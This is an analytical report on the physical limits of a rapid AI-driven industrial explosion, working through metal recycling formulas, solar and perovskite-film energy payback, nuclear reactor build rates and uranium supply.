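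AI could speed up the research, though most of it is already done for substitutes on sale. LFP's main expansion took only about four years, partly because battery companies already had factories and suppliers. Companies won't rebuild a production line for a saving that may vanish, as the saving from replacing lithium did. A severe shortage during an industrial explosion would give them a stronger reason to switch, and robots could convert the factories faster.

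Replacing one scarce material can also create dependence on another. As Graedel and colleagues recount, a conflict in Zaire cut cobalt supplies in the 1970s, and researchers at General Motors and elsewhere developed magnets without cobalt. Their work led to the neodymium magnets that robot makers now depend on.

Durability tests are harder to shorten than research. A standard test for solar panels keeps them in hot, damp air for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to imitate years outdoors. On the test path the economy would grow by only 8% in that time, so the delay is small if the test catches every fault. But the faults in aluminum house wiring took years to show up. If a fault in a new motor or cable took three years to appear, seven-eighths of the machines on the test path would be less than three years old when the first ones failed, and all of these newer machines could have the same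 fault.

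## Why recycling supplies little during rapid growth

Unlike fuel, metal isn't destroyed by use. A copper cable still contains nearly all its copper after 40 years. But metal only becomes available again when a product wears out, and in a growing economy, the products wearing out this year were made when factories produced fewer of them. Even with good recycling, a rapidly growing economy therefore still needs a lot of mining.

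### How much demand can scrap meet?

Suppose that use of a metal doubles every T years and that every product lasts L years. The products that wear out this year contain as much metal as factories used L years ago, which is this year's use divided by 2^(L/T). If recyclers recover a fraction r of that metal, the share of this year's demand they can meet is

scrap share = r / 2^(L/T)

The exponent L/T is the number of times use doubles during a product's life. *Is recycling “part of the solution”?* (Grosse, 2010) derives the same result from yearly growth rates. In the table, recyclers recover half the metal.

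| Case | Doublings during a product's life | Share of demand met by scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Copper use growing 3% a year, products lasting 30 years | 1.3 | 21% |
| Test path, products lasting 20 years | 20 | half a millionth |
| Test path, equipment lasting one year | 1 | 25% |

The first case is close to present conditions. Copper demand rose about 4% in China and 2% elsewhere in 2025, according to Informist's *Global copper market surplus widens to 380,000 tn in 2025* (2026). In the second case, factories used about a millionth as much metal 20 years earlier, so recovering all of it would meet less than a millionth of demand.

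The share would fall that low only after 20 years of yearly doubling. Until then, scrap would come from products made before full automation. If scrap met 21% of copper demand at the start, and scrap supply grew 3% a year while demand doubled every year, scrap would meet 11% of demand after one year, 3% after three and less than 1% after five.

Some products also fail early. Glöser, Soulier and Tercero Espinoza (2013), in *Dynamic Analysis of Global Copper Flows*, found that at past growth rates it hardly matters whether a model gives products a fixed lifetime or a range of lifetimes. On the test path it would matter much more. If 5% of the metal went into products that failed after a year, recovering half of that metal would meet about 1.3% of demand. This is thousands of times more than in the second case, but still very little.

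Building equipment to last only a year would not by itself reduce mining, even though recycling would supply a larger share of the metal. Suppose the metal in working machines doubles every year. If machines last 20 years, mines must supply about 0.69 tonnes a year for each tonne in use. If they last one year, factories need 1.39 tonnes, because they also have to replace the old machines. Recovering half the old metal provides 0.35 tonnes, so mines must supply the other 1.04, which is 50% more than for the 20-year machines. Even with perfect recovery, the one-year machines would need as much mined metal as the 20-year ones. Short-lived equipment saves mined metal only if each machine contains less of it, as might be true of some cheap solar panels.

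Grosse also calculates how long recycling delays the exhaustion of a deposit. In terms of doubling time, the most it can add is

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − scrap share))

If copper use grows 3% a year, the delay is about eight years. On the test path, it is five months if equipment lasts one year and 22 seconds if products last 20 years.

### How the formula compares with actual recycling

Recycling figures often measure different things. The recovery rate, r, is the share of discarded metal that recyclers turn back into usable metal. Eurometaux (2012), a European trade association, points out that this rate doesn't depend on growth or on how long products last. The scrap share, which is the share of the metal supply that comes from scrap, depends on both, so a country with a high recovery rate can still get most of its metal from mines.

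The IEA's *Recycling can bring multiple benefits* puts the recycled share of copper at 33% in 2023, but this includes offcuts from factories making new products. Remelting offcuts avoids waste but adds no metal beyond what the factories had already bought. Old scrap, from products that people have finished using, supplies a much smaller share. Glöser and colleagues estimate that recyclers recovered 4.8 million tonnes of copper from old scrap in 2010, about 19% of the copper manufacturers used. McKinsey's *Copper's circular supply solution* gives an average of about 16% for 2000 to 2020.

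The table compares actual scrap shares with what perfect recovery would provide.

| Metal | Growth per year | Product life (years) | Scrap share with perfect recovery | Actual scrap share | Implied recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 3.4% | 7 | 79% | 51% | 64% |
| Copper | 3% | 25 | 48% | 19% | 40% |
| Steel | 2.4% | 40 | 39% | about 30% | up to 77% |
| Aluminum | 5.3% | 20 | 36% | 21% | 59% |

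The lead figures come from Grosse, and the aluminum share comes from RMI, a clean-energy research group. The steel share comes from *Global stagnation and regional variations in steel recycling* (2025) and probably includes offcuts, which would make the true recovery rate lower. The product lives for steel and aluminum are rough assumptions, and the calculated recovery rates depend on them. Grosse assumed that steel lasts 17 years and calculated a recovery rate of 62% from 2007 data that also included offcuts. With a 40-year life, the same data would imply a rate above 90%.

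Only copper has a separate estimate to check the formula against. Glöser and colleagues followed copper through 17 types of product and found an average recovery rate of 45%, give or take five percentage points, while the formula gives 40%. This is a weak test because both numbers depend on much the same production data.

The history of lead is better evidence. In the 1980s lead use grew by 0.7% a year, and recovering about 45% of old lead was enough to stop mine output from growing. By the 2000s recyclers recovered about 64%, helped by the growing use of lead in car batteries, which are easy to collect. But lead use was now growing by 3.4% a year, too fast for the improved recycling to offset, and mine output grew at the same rate.

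China's steel industry came closer to explosive growth. Its output rose by nearly 22% a year between 2003 and 2007, fast enough to double every three and a half years. Scrap's share of Chinese steelmaking fell from 23% in 2000 to 20% in 2004. Grosse calculates that if such growth continued, recovering 80% of old steel would delay the exhaustion of iron ore by only seven weeks.

A single country can avoid the problem by importing scrap, but the whole world can't. Turkey, the world's largest scrap importer, makes 87% of its steel from scrap, according to SteelOrbis' *Global recycled steel consumption rises despite lower crude steel output in 2025*. Worldwide, the recycled share of steelmaking has stayed near 30% for two decades, even though waste management has improved.

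### Where recyclers lose metal

Some metal never reaches a recycler. People throw small electrical goods in the trash, and companies leave old cables underground because digging them up costs more than the copper is worth. Glöser and colleagues estimate that recyclers collect 72% of the copper in demolition waste but only 5% of the copper in household trash.

Recyclers lose more metal during processing. They collect 91% of the copper in scrapped cars but recover only 49%. Shredding a car leaves some of its copper wire mixed with the steel. Copper makes steel more likely to crack during hot rolling, and steelmakers can't burn it off as they do many other impurities, because iron oxidizes first. They usually dilute contaminated scrap with new iron or turn it into products that tolerate copper, such as reinforcing bars. During rapid industrial growth, dilution would be easy because nearly all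 the iron would be new.

Other uses scatter metal too thinly to collect. Copper roofs corrode, brake pads wear to dust, and a chip may contain less than a milligram of gallium. *Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy* models how long 61 metals stay in use, including repeated recycling. Iron and similar metals last 150 years on average, non-ferrous metals 50, and specialty metals only 12.

Robots could reduce many of these losses, because much of the difficulty is the cost of labor. They could remove the wiring from cars before shredding, or sort household trash. Products discarded in 2015 contained about 12 million tonnes of copper. Recovering 90% of that amount instead of 45% would supply another 5 million tonnes a year, almost half the shortfall that the priority uses of copper would face after 2.3 years on the test path. The recovery rate could not double again, because it cannot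 exceed 100%.

### Could we dismantle today's buildings, cars and grids?

Recyclers don't have to wait for products to wear out. If metal were valuable enough, robots could take apart things that still work.

The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) estimates that products in use contained 441 million tonnes of copper in 2015. Over 26 million tonnes entered use that year and about 12 million left. If the stock kept growing by the same amount each year, it reached about 580 million tonnes by 2025, so Binder's estimate that doubling the economy would take another 800 million tonnes is probably too high.

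The amount of steel in use is harder to estimate. The *Metal Stocks in Society report*, an encyclopedia article about a United Nations study, gives a world average of more than two tonnes of iron per person, or about 15 billion tonnes in total, around 2010. Steelmakers produced roughly another 26 billion tonnes from 2011 to 2025, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Subtracting offcuts and discarded products leaves perhaps 30 billion tonnes in use today. Total output since 1950, about 68 billion tonnes, is an upper limit on the amount in use.

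The table shows how long this metal could meet all demand if recyclers recovered every tonne and mines produced nothing.

| Metal | In use now (tonnes) | Years at today's rate of use | Years on test path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 580 million | 21 | 3.9 |
| Steel | about 30 billion | 16 | 3.6 |

Nearly four years of supply from recycling amounts to only one doubling of the metal in use. The world uses about a twentieth as much copper each year as its existing products contain, so yearly use can double almost four times before the new products contain as much copper as everything that exists today. By then, no old products would be left to dismantle, and mines would have to supply the next 580 million tonnes within a year. Adding 580 million tonnes of recycled copper to the 5 billion that geologists think remain in deposits would extend supply on the test path by only about two months.

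Dismantling could do more to relieve the early shortage, because robots can strip a building much sooner than they can open a mine. Recyclers recover 65% of the copper in demolition waste. At that rate, covering the third-year shortfall of 11 million tonnes would require dismantling products that contain 17 million tonnes, or 3% of all the copper in use. The share would rise to 12% in the fourth year and 30% in the fifth, so dismantling might cover the shortage for only a year or two.

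Robots could start by recycling metal that nobody uses. By 2010, about 200 million tonnes of copper had been landfilled, dispersed or left in place after its useful life. In a study published by a recycling trade association, MM Markets (2025) estimates that the United States has 35 times as much abandoned or stockpiled copper as it recycles in a year. Much of it is in old wiring and cables, which might be slow to dig up.

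Cars wouldn't provide much copper. If the world has about 1.5 billion of them and each contains 25 kg, scrapping them all would yield at most 37 million tonnes, about 16 months of present use. Buildings hold far more, but people live and work in them. Dismantling the grid would cut off power to the new factories unless companies first replaced the copper cables with aluminum ones.

Owners would also have to agree to give up goods and buildings that contain copper. In 2025, China subsidized trade-ins of old appliances and cars while copper prices were high. Its domestic supply of copper scrap rose by only 6%, according to SMM's *China's 2025 Copper Scrap Market Landscape Reshaping*. An industrial explosion could offer owners much more in exchange, including new buildings that need less copper.

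### When growth slows

Slower growth would make recycling important again. If products last 30 years and recyclers recover 90% of their metal, scrap can meet 67% of demand when use grows by 1% a year. Grosse concludes that recycling makes a large difference to depletion only when growth is below about 1% and the recovery rate is above 80%. The IEA expects that by 2050 there will be enough copper scrap, including offcuts, to cover three-quarters of demand in theory, partly because it expects the supply of scrap to grow faster than demand after 2030.

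Recycling could suddenly become the main source of metal if an industrial explosion stopped. Once the number of machines was constant, factories would need metal only to replace worn-out machines, and each old machine would supply most of the metal for its replacement. With 90% recovery, mines would have to provide only the remaining tenth. But if factories kept making machines at their peak rate, the number of machines would keep growing, and scrap would stay scarce until the machines from the last years of the explosion wore out.

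## Solar power: silicon, factory growth and energy payback

Mining, smelting and recycling metal all take energy, and an economy that doubled every year would outgrow its oil and gas supplies within several years. Solar panels are the obvious replacement, because factories can make them from common materials and they need no fuel. But making panels also takes energy, and panel factories would have to grow far beyond their present size to supply the test path.

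### How fast solar has grown

Solar installations have grown faster than the output of any major metal. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from the IEA-linked research program IEA PVPS, estimates that the world installed 698 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of peak capacity in 2025. That is 41 times as much as in 2010.

| Period | Yearly installations at start (GW) | Yearly installations at end (GW) | Doubling time (years) |
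|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | 17 | 51 | 3.2 |
| 2015–2020 | 51 | 146 | 3.3 |
| 2020–2025 | 146 | 698 | 2.2 |
| 2022–2023 only | 242 | 465 | 1.1 |
| 2024–2025 only | 602 | 698 | 4.7 |

Between 2020 and 2025, solar installations worldwide doubled slightly faster than nickel output did in Indonesia, the fastest of the mining booms described earlier. Installations almost doubled in 2023 alone, with human crews doing the work. Solar companies can expand quickly partly because, unlike miners, they can copy the same production line almost anywhere.

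Other organizations give lower totals for 2025. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts additions at just over 600 GW. Much of the gap comes from China, where official figures for large solar farms often give the power that reaches the grid, which is less than the panels can produce in full sun.

Factories can already make more panels than are being bought. IEA PVPS estimates that the world would have to install about 1,000 GW a year to use their full capacity. Panel prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023, and manufacturers have lost almost $5 billion since early 2024. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) reports that such price falls allowed the world to install more capacity in 2025 even though investment in solar dropped 11.5%. On the test path, growth would use up the spare factory capacity in about six months.

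China added 111 GW of solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 240 GW in the same months of 2025, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The main cause was a policy change in June 2025, when China replaced fixed prices for new solar farms with auctions. Developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline. SolarPower Europe, a trade association, expects world installations to fall by 8% in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026).

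This slowdown shows that a solar economy needs more than panels, though it is weak evidence of how fast factories could make panels if buyers wanted them. Xiao (2026), in *China's new PV installations plunge 51% year-on-year in January–April*, lists limited room on the grid among the causes. Some grids already get more power at midday than they can use, so operators have to switch panels off. In the United States, shortages of electrical equipment have also delayed grid connections.

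### How much power the panels supply

Solar panels generated around 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025, says IEA* (2026). That is an average of 0.32 TW, or about 13% of peak capacity after allowing for panels that started partway through the year. Panels in sunny places average 20% or more, but many of today's panels are on rooftops or in cloudy countries.

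At a capacity factor of 13%, the panels installed in 2025 supply an average of 0.09 TW, or 2.5% of the world's electricity. Supplying all 3.6 TW of the world's electricity would take 28 TW of peak capacity, or 18 TW at sunny sites.

If electricity supply doubled every year and all the new supply came from solar, installations would have to start at 12 to 19 TW of peak capacity a year, 18 to 28 times the 2025 figure. Solar factory capacity would never catch up if it only doubled every year, because the installations needed would double too. If it quadrupled every year, it would catch up in between four and five years. Until then, fossil fuels would have to cover most of the gap, or the economy would have to grow more slowly.

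### From quartz to a solar cell

Silicon makes up about 28% of the Earth's crust by weight, so it is unlikely to run out. But nearly all of it is combined with oxygen, and solar cells need it in a very pure form. Even tiny amounts of some metals trap the electric charges that sunlight releases in the cell. The electricity figures in this section are rough values for modern plants.

| Step | What happens | Electricity (kilowatt-hours per kg of silicon) |
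|---|---|---|
| Smelting | An electric furnace heats quartz with coal or charcoal, whose carbon removes the oxygen. The silicon is about 99% pure. | 12 |
| Purification | Plants turn the silicon into a chlorine compound, distill it, and deposit pure silicon on hot rods. The product is polysilicon. | 55 |
| Crystal growth | Machines melt the polysilicon and slowly pull a single large crystal out of the melt. | 30 |

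Wire saws then cut the crystal into wafers. Other machines add small amounts of elements such as phosphorus and boron, which create an electric field inside the wafer. When light frees charges in the silicon, the field drives them toward the metal contacts. Manufacturers are now trying to replace the silver in these contacts with copper.

A silicon wafer 130 micrometers thick weighs about 300 grams per square meter. If a cell turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, a square meter produces 250 watts in full sun, so the cell needs 1.2 grams of silicon per watt. Sawing and trimming waste some additional silicon, which brings the total to about 2 grams per watt.

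At that rate, enough panels to match today's electricity supply would need 36 to 56 million tonnes of polysilicon, which would take roughly 100 to 150 million tonnes of quartz to make. Builders use around 50 billion tonnes of sand and gravel a year, so the amount of rock isn't a problem, although smelters need purer quartz than builders do.

The electricity is a larger burden. The three steps in the table would use between 3,500 and 5,400 terawatt-hours, 11% to 17% of what the world now generates in a year. Still, a panel at today's average output would generate as much electricity as was used to make its silicon in about two months. Most of the energy used to build a solar farm goes into things other than silicon, including glass, aluminum frames, steel supports and cables.

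Silicon purification plants could also slow growth, because they are large chemical works that take up to two years to build. Between 2020 and 2022, wafer factories opened faster than these plants, and the price of polysilicon rose roughly fivefold. By 2024, new plants had brought the price back to about its 2020 level.

Geology matters most for the crucibles, the quartz bowls that hold the molten silicon. At more than 1,400°C, the silicon slowly dissolves their inner walls, and any impurities in the quartz end up in the crystal. The inner layer therefore has to be extremely pure, and much of the best natural quartz comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane flooded the town in September 2024 and stopped the mines for several weeks.

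Each crucible lasts long enough to produce several tonnes of silicon, so the industry uses far less of this quartz than of the ordinary kind. It could replace the high-purity quartz with a more expensive synthetic version, which chemical companies make for optical fibers from silicon tetrachloride, a by-product of polysilicon plants. Panel makers could also go back to casting silicon in blocks, as most did until about 2018. Casting works with less pure crucibles but produces slightly less efficient cells. A shortage of high-purity quartz might raise costs or delay new factories, but it probably wouldn't limit solar power for long.

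### Why payback time limits growth

Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy that was used to build it. Suppose that existing panels supply P watts on average and that the supply grows at a continuous rate g. Builders must then add gP watts of average output a year. If the payback time is T years, each of those watts takes T watt-years of energy to build, so construction uses gTP. Dividing by P gives

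share of output spent on building more = g × T

With a payback time of one year, building new panels on the test path would take 69% of the power that the panels produce, leaving 31% for everything else. When gT, the growth rate times the payback time, reaches 1, no power is left for other uses, so an economy that runs only on these panels cannot grow faster than 1/T.

| Payback time | Share of output, test path | Share of output, two-year doubling | Fastest possible doubling |
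|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 139% (impossible) | 69% | 1.4 years |
| 1.57 years | 109% (impossible) | 54% | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 69% | 35% | 8 months |
| 6 months | 35% | 17% | 4 months |
| 10 days | 2% | 1% | 7 days |

Delays make this worse, because builders use the energy before the panels produce any. If they use it L years before the panels start producing, the share becomes gT × e^(gL). On the test path, with a one-year payback, an average delay of six months raises the share from 69% to 98%.

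The solar industry may already have broken this limit once. In 2011 installed capacity grew from 41 GW to 72 GW, a continuous rate of 0.56 per year. If the payback time was then two years, making new panels took more energy than all the existing ones produced. Coal and other sources would have supplied the difference. They could do so again early in an industrial explosion, so the limit would only become strict once solar supplied most of the world's energy.

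Published energy payback times can understate the real figure for an economy that runs on solar power, because many studies credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. That fuel often contains about three times as much energy as the electricity. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's large solar farms take about a year to repay the energy in their materials if only the electricity is counted.

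### How much slower would a solar economy grow?

Binder estimated this by changing the power supply in his model of the American economy. He took cost projections from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory and worked out which industries would supply the parts for each kind of power plant. He then replaced the fossil fuels used in every industry with electricity, substituting one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel energy. The results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* depend on which year's projected costs he used.

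| Power source | Growth rate, 2023 costs | Growth rate, 2030 costs | Growth rate, 2035 costs | Doubling time, 2030 costs (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.0 |

The same model gives a rate of 0.79 with fossil fuels. At 2030 costs, switching to solar panels alone lowers the rate to 0.68, and adding batteries lowers it to 0.45. Batteries therefore account for about two-thirds of the slowdown.

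The figure for solar without storage is too optimistic, because the model still assumes that factories run day and night. Four-hour batteries wouldn't get them through a night, and Binder leaves out extra transmission lines and backup power. His three-to-one ratio is reasonable for engines, which waste most of their fuel as heat. An electric furnace saves much less, which matters in an economy that makes so much metal. On the other hand, he uses American costs, and panels are cheaper in most other countries.

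Storing enough electricity for a 12-hour night at today's average rate of use would take 43 terawatt-hours of batteries, about 20 years of lithium-ion production at the 2025 rate. If they were all lithium iron phosphate batteries, they would contain nearly 5 million tonnes of lithium, which is 17 years of mine output but only a sixth of reserves. Sodium-ion batteries would need no lithium. Some factories could also shut down at night, but then they would need more machines to produce the same amount.

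In a later part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated a payback time for each industry. This is the time its equipment takes to produce as much output as went into replacing that equipment, including everything suppliers used. The payback time is 1.57 years for electricity from today's large solar farms and 29 days for machine tools, the next slowest industry he lists.

Electricity alone would then limit growth to 0.64 per year, just short of the 0.69 that the test path needs. The whole solar economy reaches only 0.48, because other industries also need equipment. The 0.48 is up from the earlier 0.45, mainly because Binder now leaves out equipment that only serves human workers. With that change, a fossil-fuel economy reaches 1.15.

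### A solar panel that lasts one year

Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for about 25 years. Binder argues that such long-lived panels make little sense in an economy that doubles every few months, so he designed one that would last only a year.

One proposed alternative to silicon panels is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, would replace the silicon. Each layer would be half a micrometer thick, less than a hundredth as thick as a silicon wafer. The whole film would weigh about 100 grams per square meter, compared with more than 10 kg for an ordinary glass panel.

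Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of sunlight into electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square meter over day and night, it would supply

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square meter

Making a square meter of the film takes about 4.1 megajoules, or 0.1 megajoules per watt of average output. One watt takes 11.6 days to produce a megajoule, so generating the energy used to make the film alone would take a little over a day.

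Getting the power to a factory takes much more energy than making the film. In the version with storage and a 1,000 km power line, cables, converters and the line account for 64% of the energy, storage for 19% and the panels for 17%. Sending a terawatt 1,000 km takes about 3 million tonnes of aluminum for wires and 13 million tonnes of steel for towers. Without storage, the line has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much aluminum. Building factories next to the panels would avoid most of this.

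Storage would come from iron-air batteries, which release energy as iron rusts and store it when a current turns the rust back into iron. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but they take far less energy to build because iron ore is so cheap.

A payback time of ten days doesn't mean the system could double in a week, because someone also has to build the factories that make it. An aluminum smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, and in a year it produces metal that took 62 terajoules to make. The cell would therefore have to run for about 16 days before making the metal had used as much energy as building the cell. This hardly matters in an economy that grows slowly, because the cell runs for years, but it matters in one that grows so fast that most cells are only a few weeks old.

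Binder adds up these factory costs for 36 processes. The limit on growth then becomes

g × T₀ + g² × K = 1

where T₀ is the payback time without factories and K measures the energy tied up in them. With storage and a 1,000 km line, T₀ is 10.4 days and K is 154 square days. Solving for g gives a doubling time of 13 days, and the time needed to process materials and build factories raises it to 16.

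| Design | Payback time without factories (days) | Doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 | 9 |
| Factories beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 16 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 23 |

These times could stretch to about a month if transport between factories is slow or if the factories are heavier. When Binder assumes that factories need as much equipment as they do today, the doubling time with storage and a long line is 32 days.

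Most of the gain comes from using less material, because manufacturers have limited room to cut the energy used to make it. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows. If every process reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from about ten days to three and a half.

### What the film would need

The film uses several elements that the world produces in small amounts. The table gives Binder's estimates of how much of each element the version with storage and a long line would need to supply an average of 100 TW or 1,000 TW of electricity. The last column shows when the test path would need more than today's reserves, if the system started by matching the world's present 19 TW of primary energy and doubled every year.

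| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 1.7 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | 4.8 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 5.9 |

If an electric economy needed only a third as much energy, each date would come about a year and a half later. But Binder counts only the equipment in use at one time. That equipment lasts just a year, so the test path would take twice as much material, and each element would run out a year sooner unless recyclers recovered it.

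Iodine production would fall short long before reserves ran out. A system that supplied 18 TW would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, and the world produces only a little over 30,000 tonnes a year. Seawater holds far more than needed, at about 0.06 grams per cubic meter. Pumping enough of it would add less than two days to the energy payback time, according to the formula used earlier for copper and lithium, but would still require building the pumps and extraction plants. Cesium would be harder to find, but Binder thinks that designs without it should be possible.

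Several parts of the design have never worked outside a laboratory, or for as long as it requires:

- Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the lab, but no factory makes them on a large scale. Water, heat and light all damage perovskites, and the film would have to keep them working outdoors for a year behind a very thin barrier.
- Researchers have tested the battery's iron-based catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and a year is 8,760.
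- Nobody has shown that machines could lay such thin plastic over huge areas and keep it flat and clean through storms.
- The perovskite contains lead. A 100 TW system would hold about 6 million tonnes of it in plastic that falls apart within a few years, so workers or robots would have to collect all the old film.

The factory estimates are also less certain than their precision suggests. Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to size the factories and estimate how long each would take to build. Most of the estimated build times are two to three weeks, and no company has built a smelter or chip factory nearly that fast. He also says robots and chips might slow growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze.

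The test path doesn't need anything this fast. With a ten-day payback time, doubling once a year while replacing the film every year would take about 4% of the film's output, or about 40% if the payback time were ten times longer. Ordinary silicon panels might also be good enough. If lighter frames and thinner glass halved their 1.57-year payback time, growth on the test path would become possible, but it would take 54% of their output before accounting for delays, leaving less than half for the rest of the economy.

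## Nuclear fission and fusion: build rates and fuel

Nuclear reactors run day and night, so an economy powered by them would need far fewer batteries than a solar one. In Binder's model, this economy could double about every 1.4 years, slightly faster than one with solar panels and four-hour batteries. To do so, it would have to build and fuel reactors much faster than any country ever has.

According to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), reactors supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2025. Their capacity was 400 GW at the end of the year, only 2 GW more than a year earlier, because three reactors joined the grid and seven closed. Construction began on eleven reactors, nine in China and two in Russia, and 82 GW was under construction by August 2026. The IEA instead counts 420 GW in operation and 78 GW under construction.

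Reactors produced about 84% of their maximum output on average, so supplying all 3.6 TW of the world's electricity would take about 4,300 GW of capacity. If electricity supply doubled every year and reactors provided all the growth, builders would have to add that much capacity in the first year alone.

### The fastest build-outs

| Country and period | Capacity added per year (GW) | Time to build a reactor (years) | Main limits |
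|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1970–1980 | about 4.5 | 9 on average, including later reactors | Weak demand, high interest rates, changing safety rules |
| France, 1980–1990 | 5 | 6.3 on average | Too little demand |
| China, 2016–2024 | 3 | 5–7 | Government approvals and sites |

**United States.** American power companies ordered dozens of reactors in the 1960s. Capacity then rose from about 7 GW in 1970 to 32 GW in 1974, doubling in less than two years on average. As with mines, long construction times didn't prevent rapid growth. But electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and regulators changed the safety rules while many reactors were half-built. Companies cancelled 138 reactors, some already under construction, according to Global Chance, a French association critical of nuclear power.

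France's state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of the same design, which it based on an American one. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, reports that the first batch took an average of 63 months to build. The last took 126 months, after engineers had switched to a new French design. Construction costs per kilowatt more than doubled over the program, even excluding the last batch.

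France slowed construction after 1981 because it was building more than it could use. Planners had forecast in 1973 that the country would use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used only 303. An industrial explosion wouldn't be short of demand in this way. If the whole world built reactors as fast per person as France did in the 1980s, it would add about 750 GW a year and reach 4,300 GW in just under six years.

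**China.** Chinese companies build reactors in batches of six to ten and make most of the main parts themselves, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). China had 58.7 GW of nuclear capacity in May 2026. The International Energy Agency expects it to have 100 GW by around 2030, which would require adding roughly 9 GW a year.

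The Chinese government controls how fast the country builds reactors. *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026) reports that it has approved 49 since 2022, about ten a year, at about $3 billion each. It has also kept new plants on the coast since the 2011 Fukushima accident. At Chinese prices, 4,300 GW of reactors would cost $11 trillion to $13 trillion, around 40% of what the world invests in a year.

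### What would slow reactor construction?

A large reactor's pressure vessel has steel walls about 20 centimeters thick. Manufacturers forge its biggest parts from ingots that can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and few presses can handle them. In the late 2000s, Japan Steel Works made most of these parts. China, South Korea and others have since built their own presses, so investment can fix the shortage, but new presses and vessels both take years to build.

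Skilled labor has been a bigger problem in countries that stopped building reactors. Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years, partly because workers had to redo faulty welds. Robots could end the shortage of welders and engineers, and once one robot learned to weld properly, the rest could copy it. Licensing would still depend on governments, which have good reason to be cautious about thousands of machine-built reactors of a new design.

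Reactors ordered on the day of full automation would come too late to keep up with demand, even without construction delays. If they took five years to build, the economy on the test path would have grown to 32 times its original size. Supplying all of its electricity would take about 138,000 one-gigawatt reactors, and builders would have had to start all of them while the economy was still small. Japan built one large reactor in just over three years in the 1990s, but even in that time the economy on the test path would grow about ninefold.

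Small modular reactors might be quicker to build, because factories could make most of each reactor and ship it to the site. They also don't need the largest forgings. The IEA lists only two in operation, one on land in China and one on a Russian ship. Two more are under construction, a 125-megawatt reactor in China and a 300-megawatt one in Russia. Canada, South Korea, Britain and the United States are likely to start building some soon. Many designs still need licenses and a first working plant. Nobody knows how quickly factories could make small reactors, so they are the main reason to think nuclear power could grow much faster than it has.

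Governments' current targets are far more modest, adding up to 1,457 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050. The World Nuclear Association calculates that tripling capacity by then would require about six times as many construction starts a year by the mid-2030s. On the test path, the economy would more than triple in under two years.

### How long would uranium last?

The usual source for uranium statistics is the Red Book, a joint report by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 2026 edition puts identified resources at just over 8.1 million tonnes, counting only uranium recoverable for less than $260 a kilogram, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026).

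Reactors use about 210 tonnes of natural uranium per gigawatt-year of electricity they produce, so supplying all of today's electricity would take about 770,000 tonnes a year. *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand* (Campbell, 2026) gives the Red Book's figures as 64,500 tonnes a year for 378 GW of reactors. That is 171 tonnes per gigawatt of capacity, but reactors don't run at full power all the time, so they use more than that per gigawatt-year produced. The commonly quoted figure of about 170 tonnes per gigawatt-year is therefore slightly too optimistic. It implies that supplying all electricity would take roughly 600,000 tonnes a year and that uranium resources would last 13 or 14 years.

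| Share of electricity from reactors | Uranium use at start (tonnes a year) | Years at constant use | Years on test path | Years with two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9%, as now | 64,500 | 126 | 6.5 | 11 |
| All of it | 770,000 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The dates for rapid growth are too late because they leave out each new reactor's first load of fuel, which takes roughly twice as much uranium as a year's refueling. When capacity doubles every year, these first loads would more than double uranium use and make each test-path date about a year earlier.

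Uranium resources would probably grow if prices rose. Even at $260 a kilogram, uranium adds only about 0.6 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, so power companies could afford to pay several times as much. But on the test path, ten times as much uranium would last only about three years longer.

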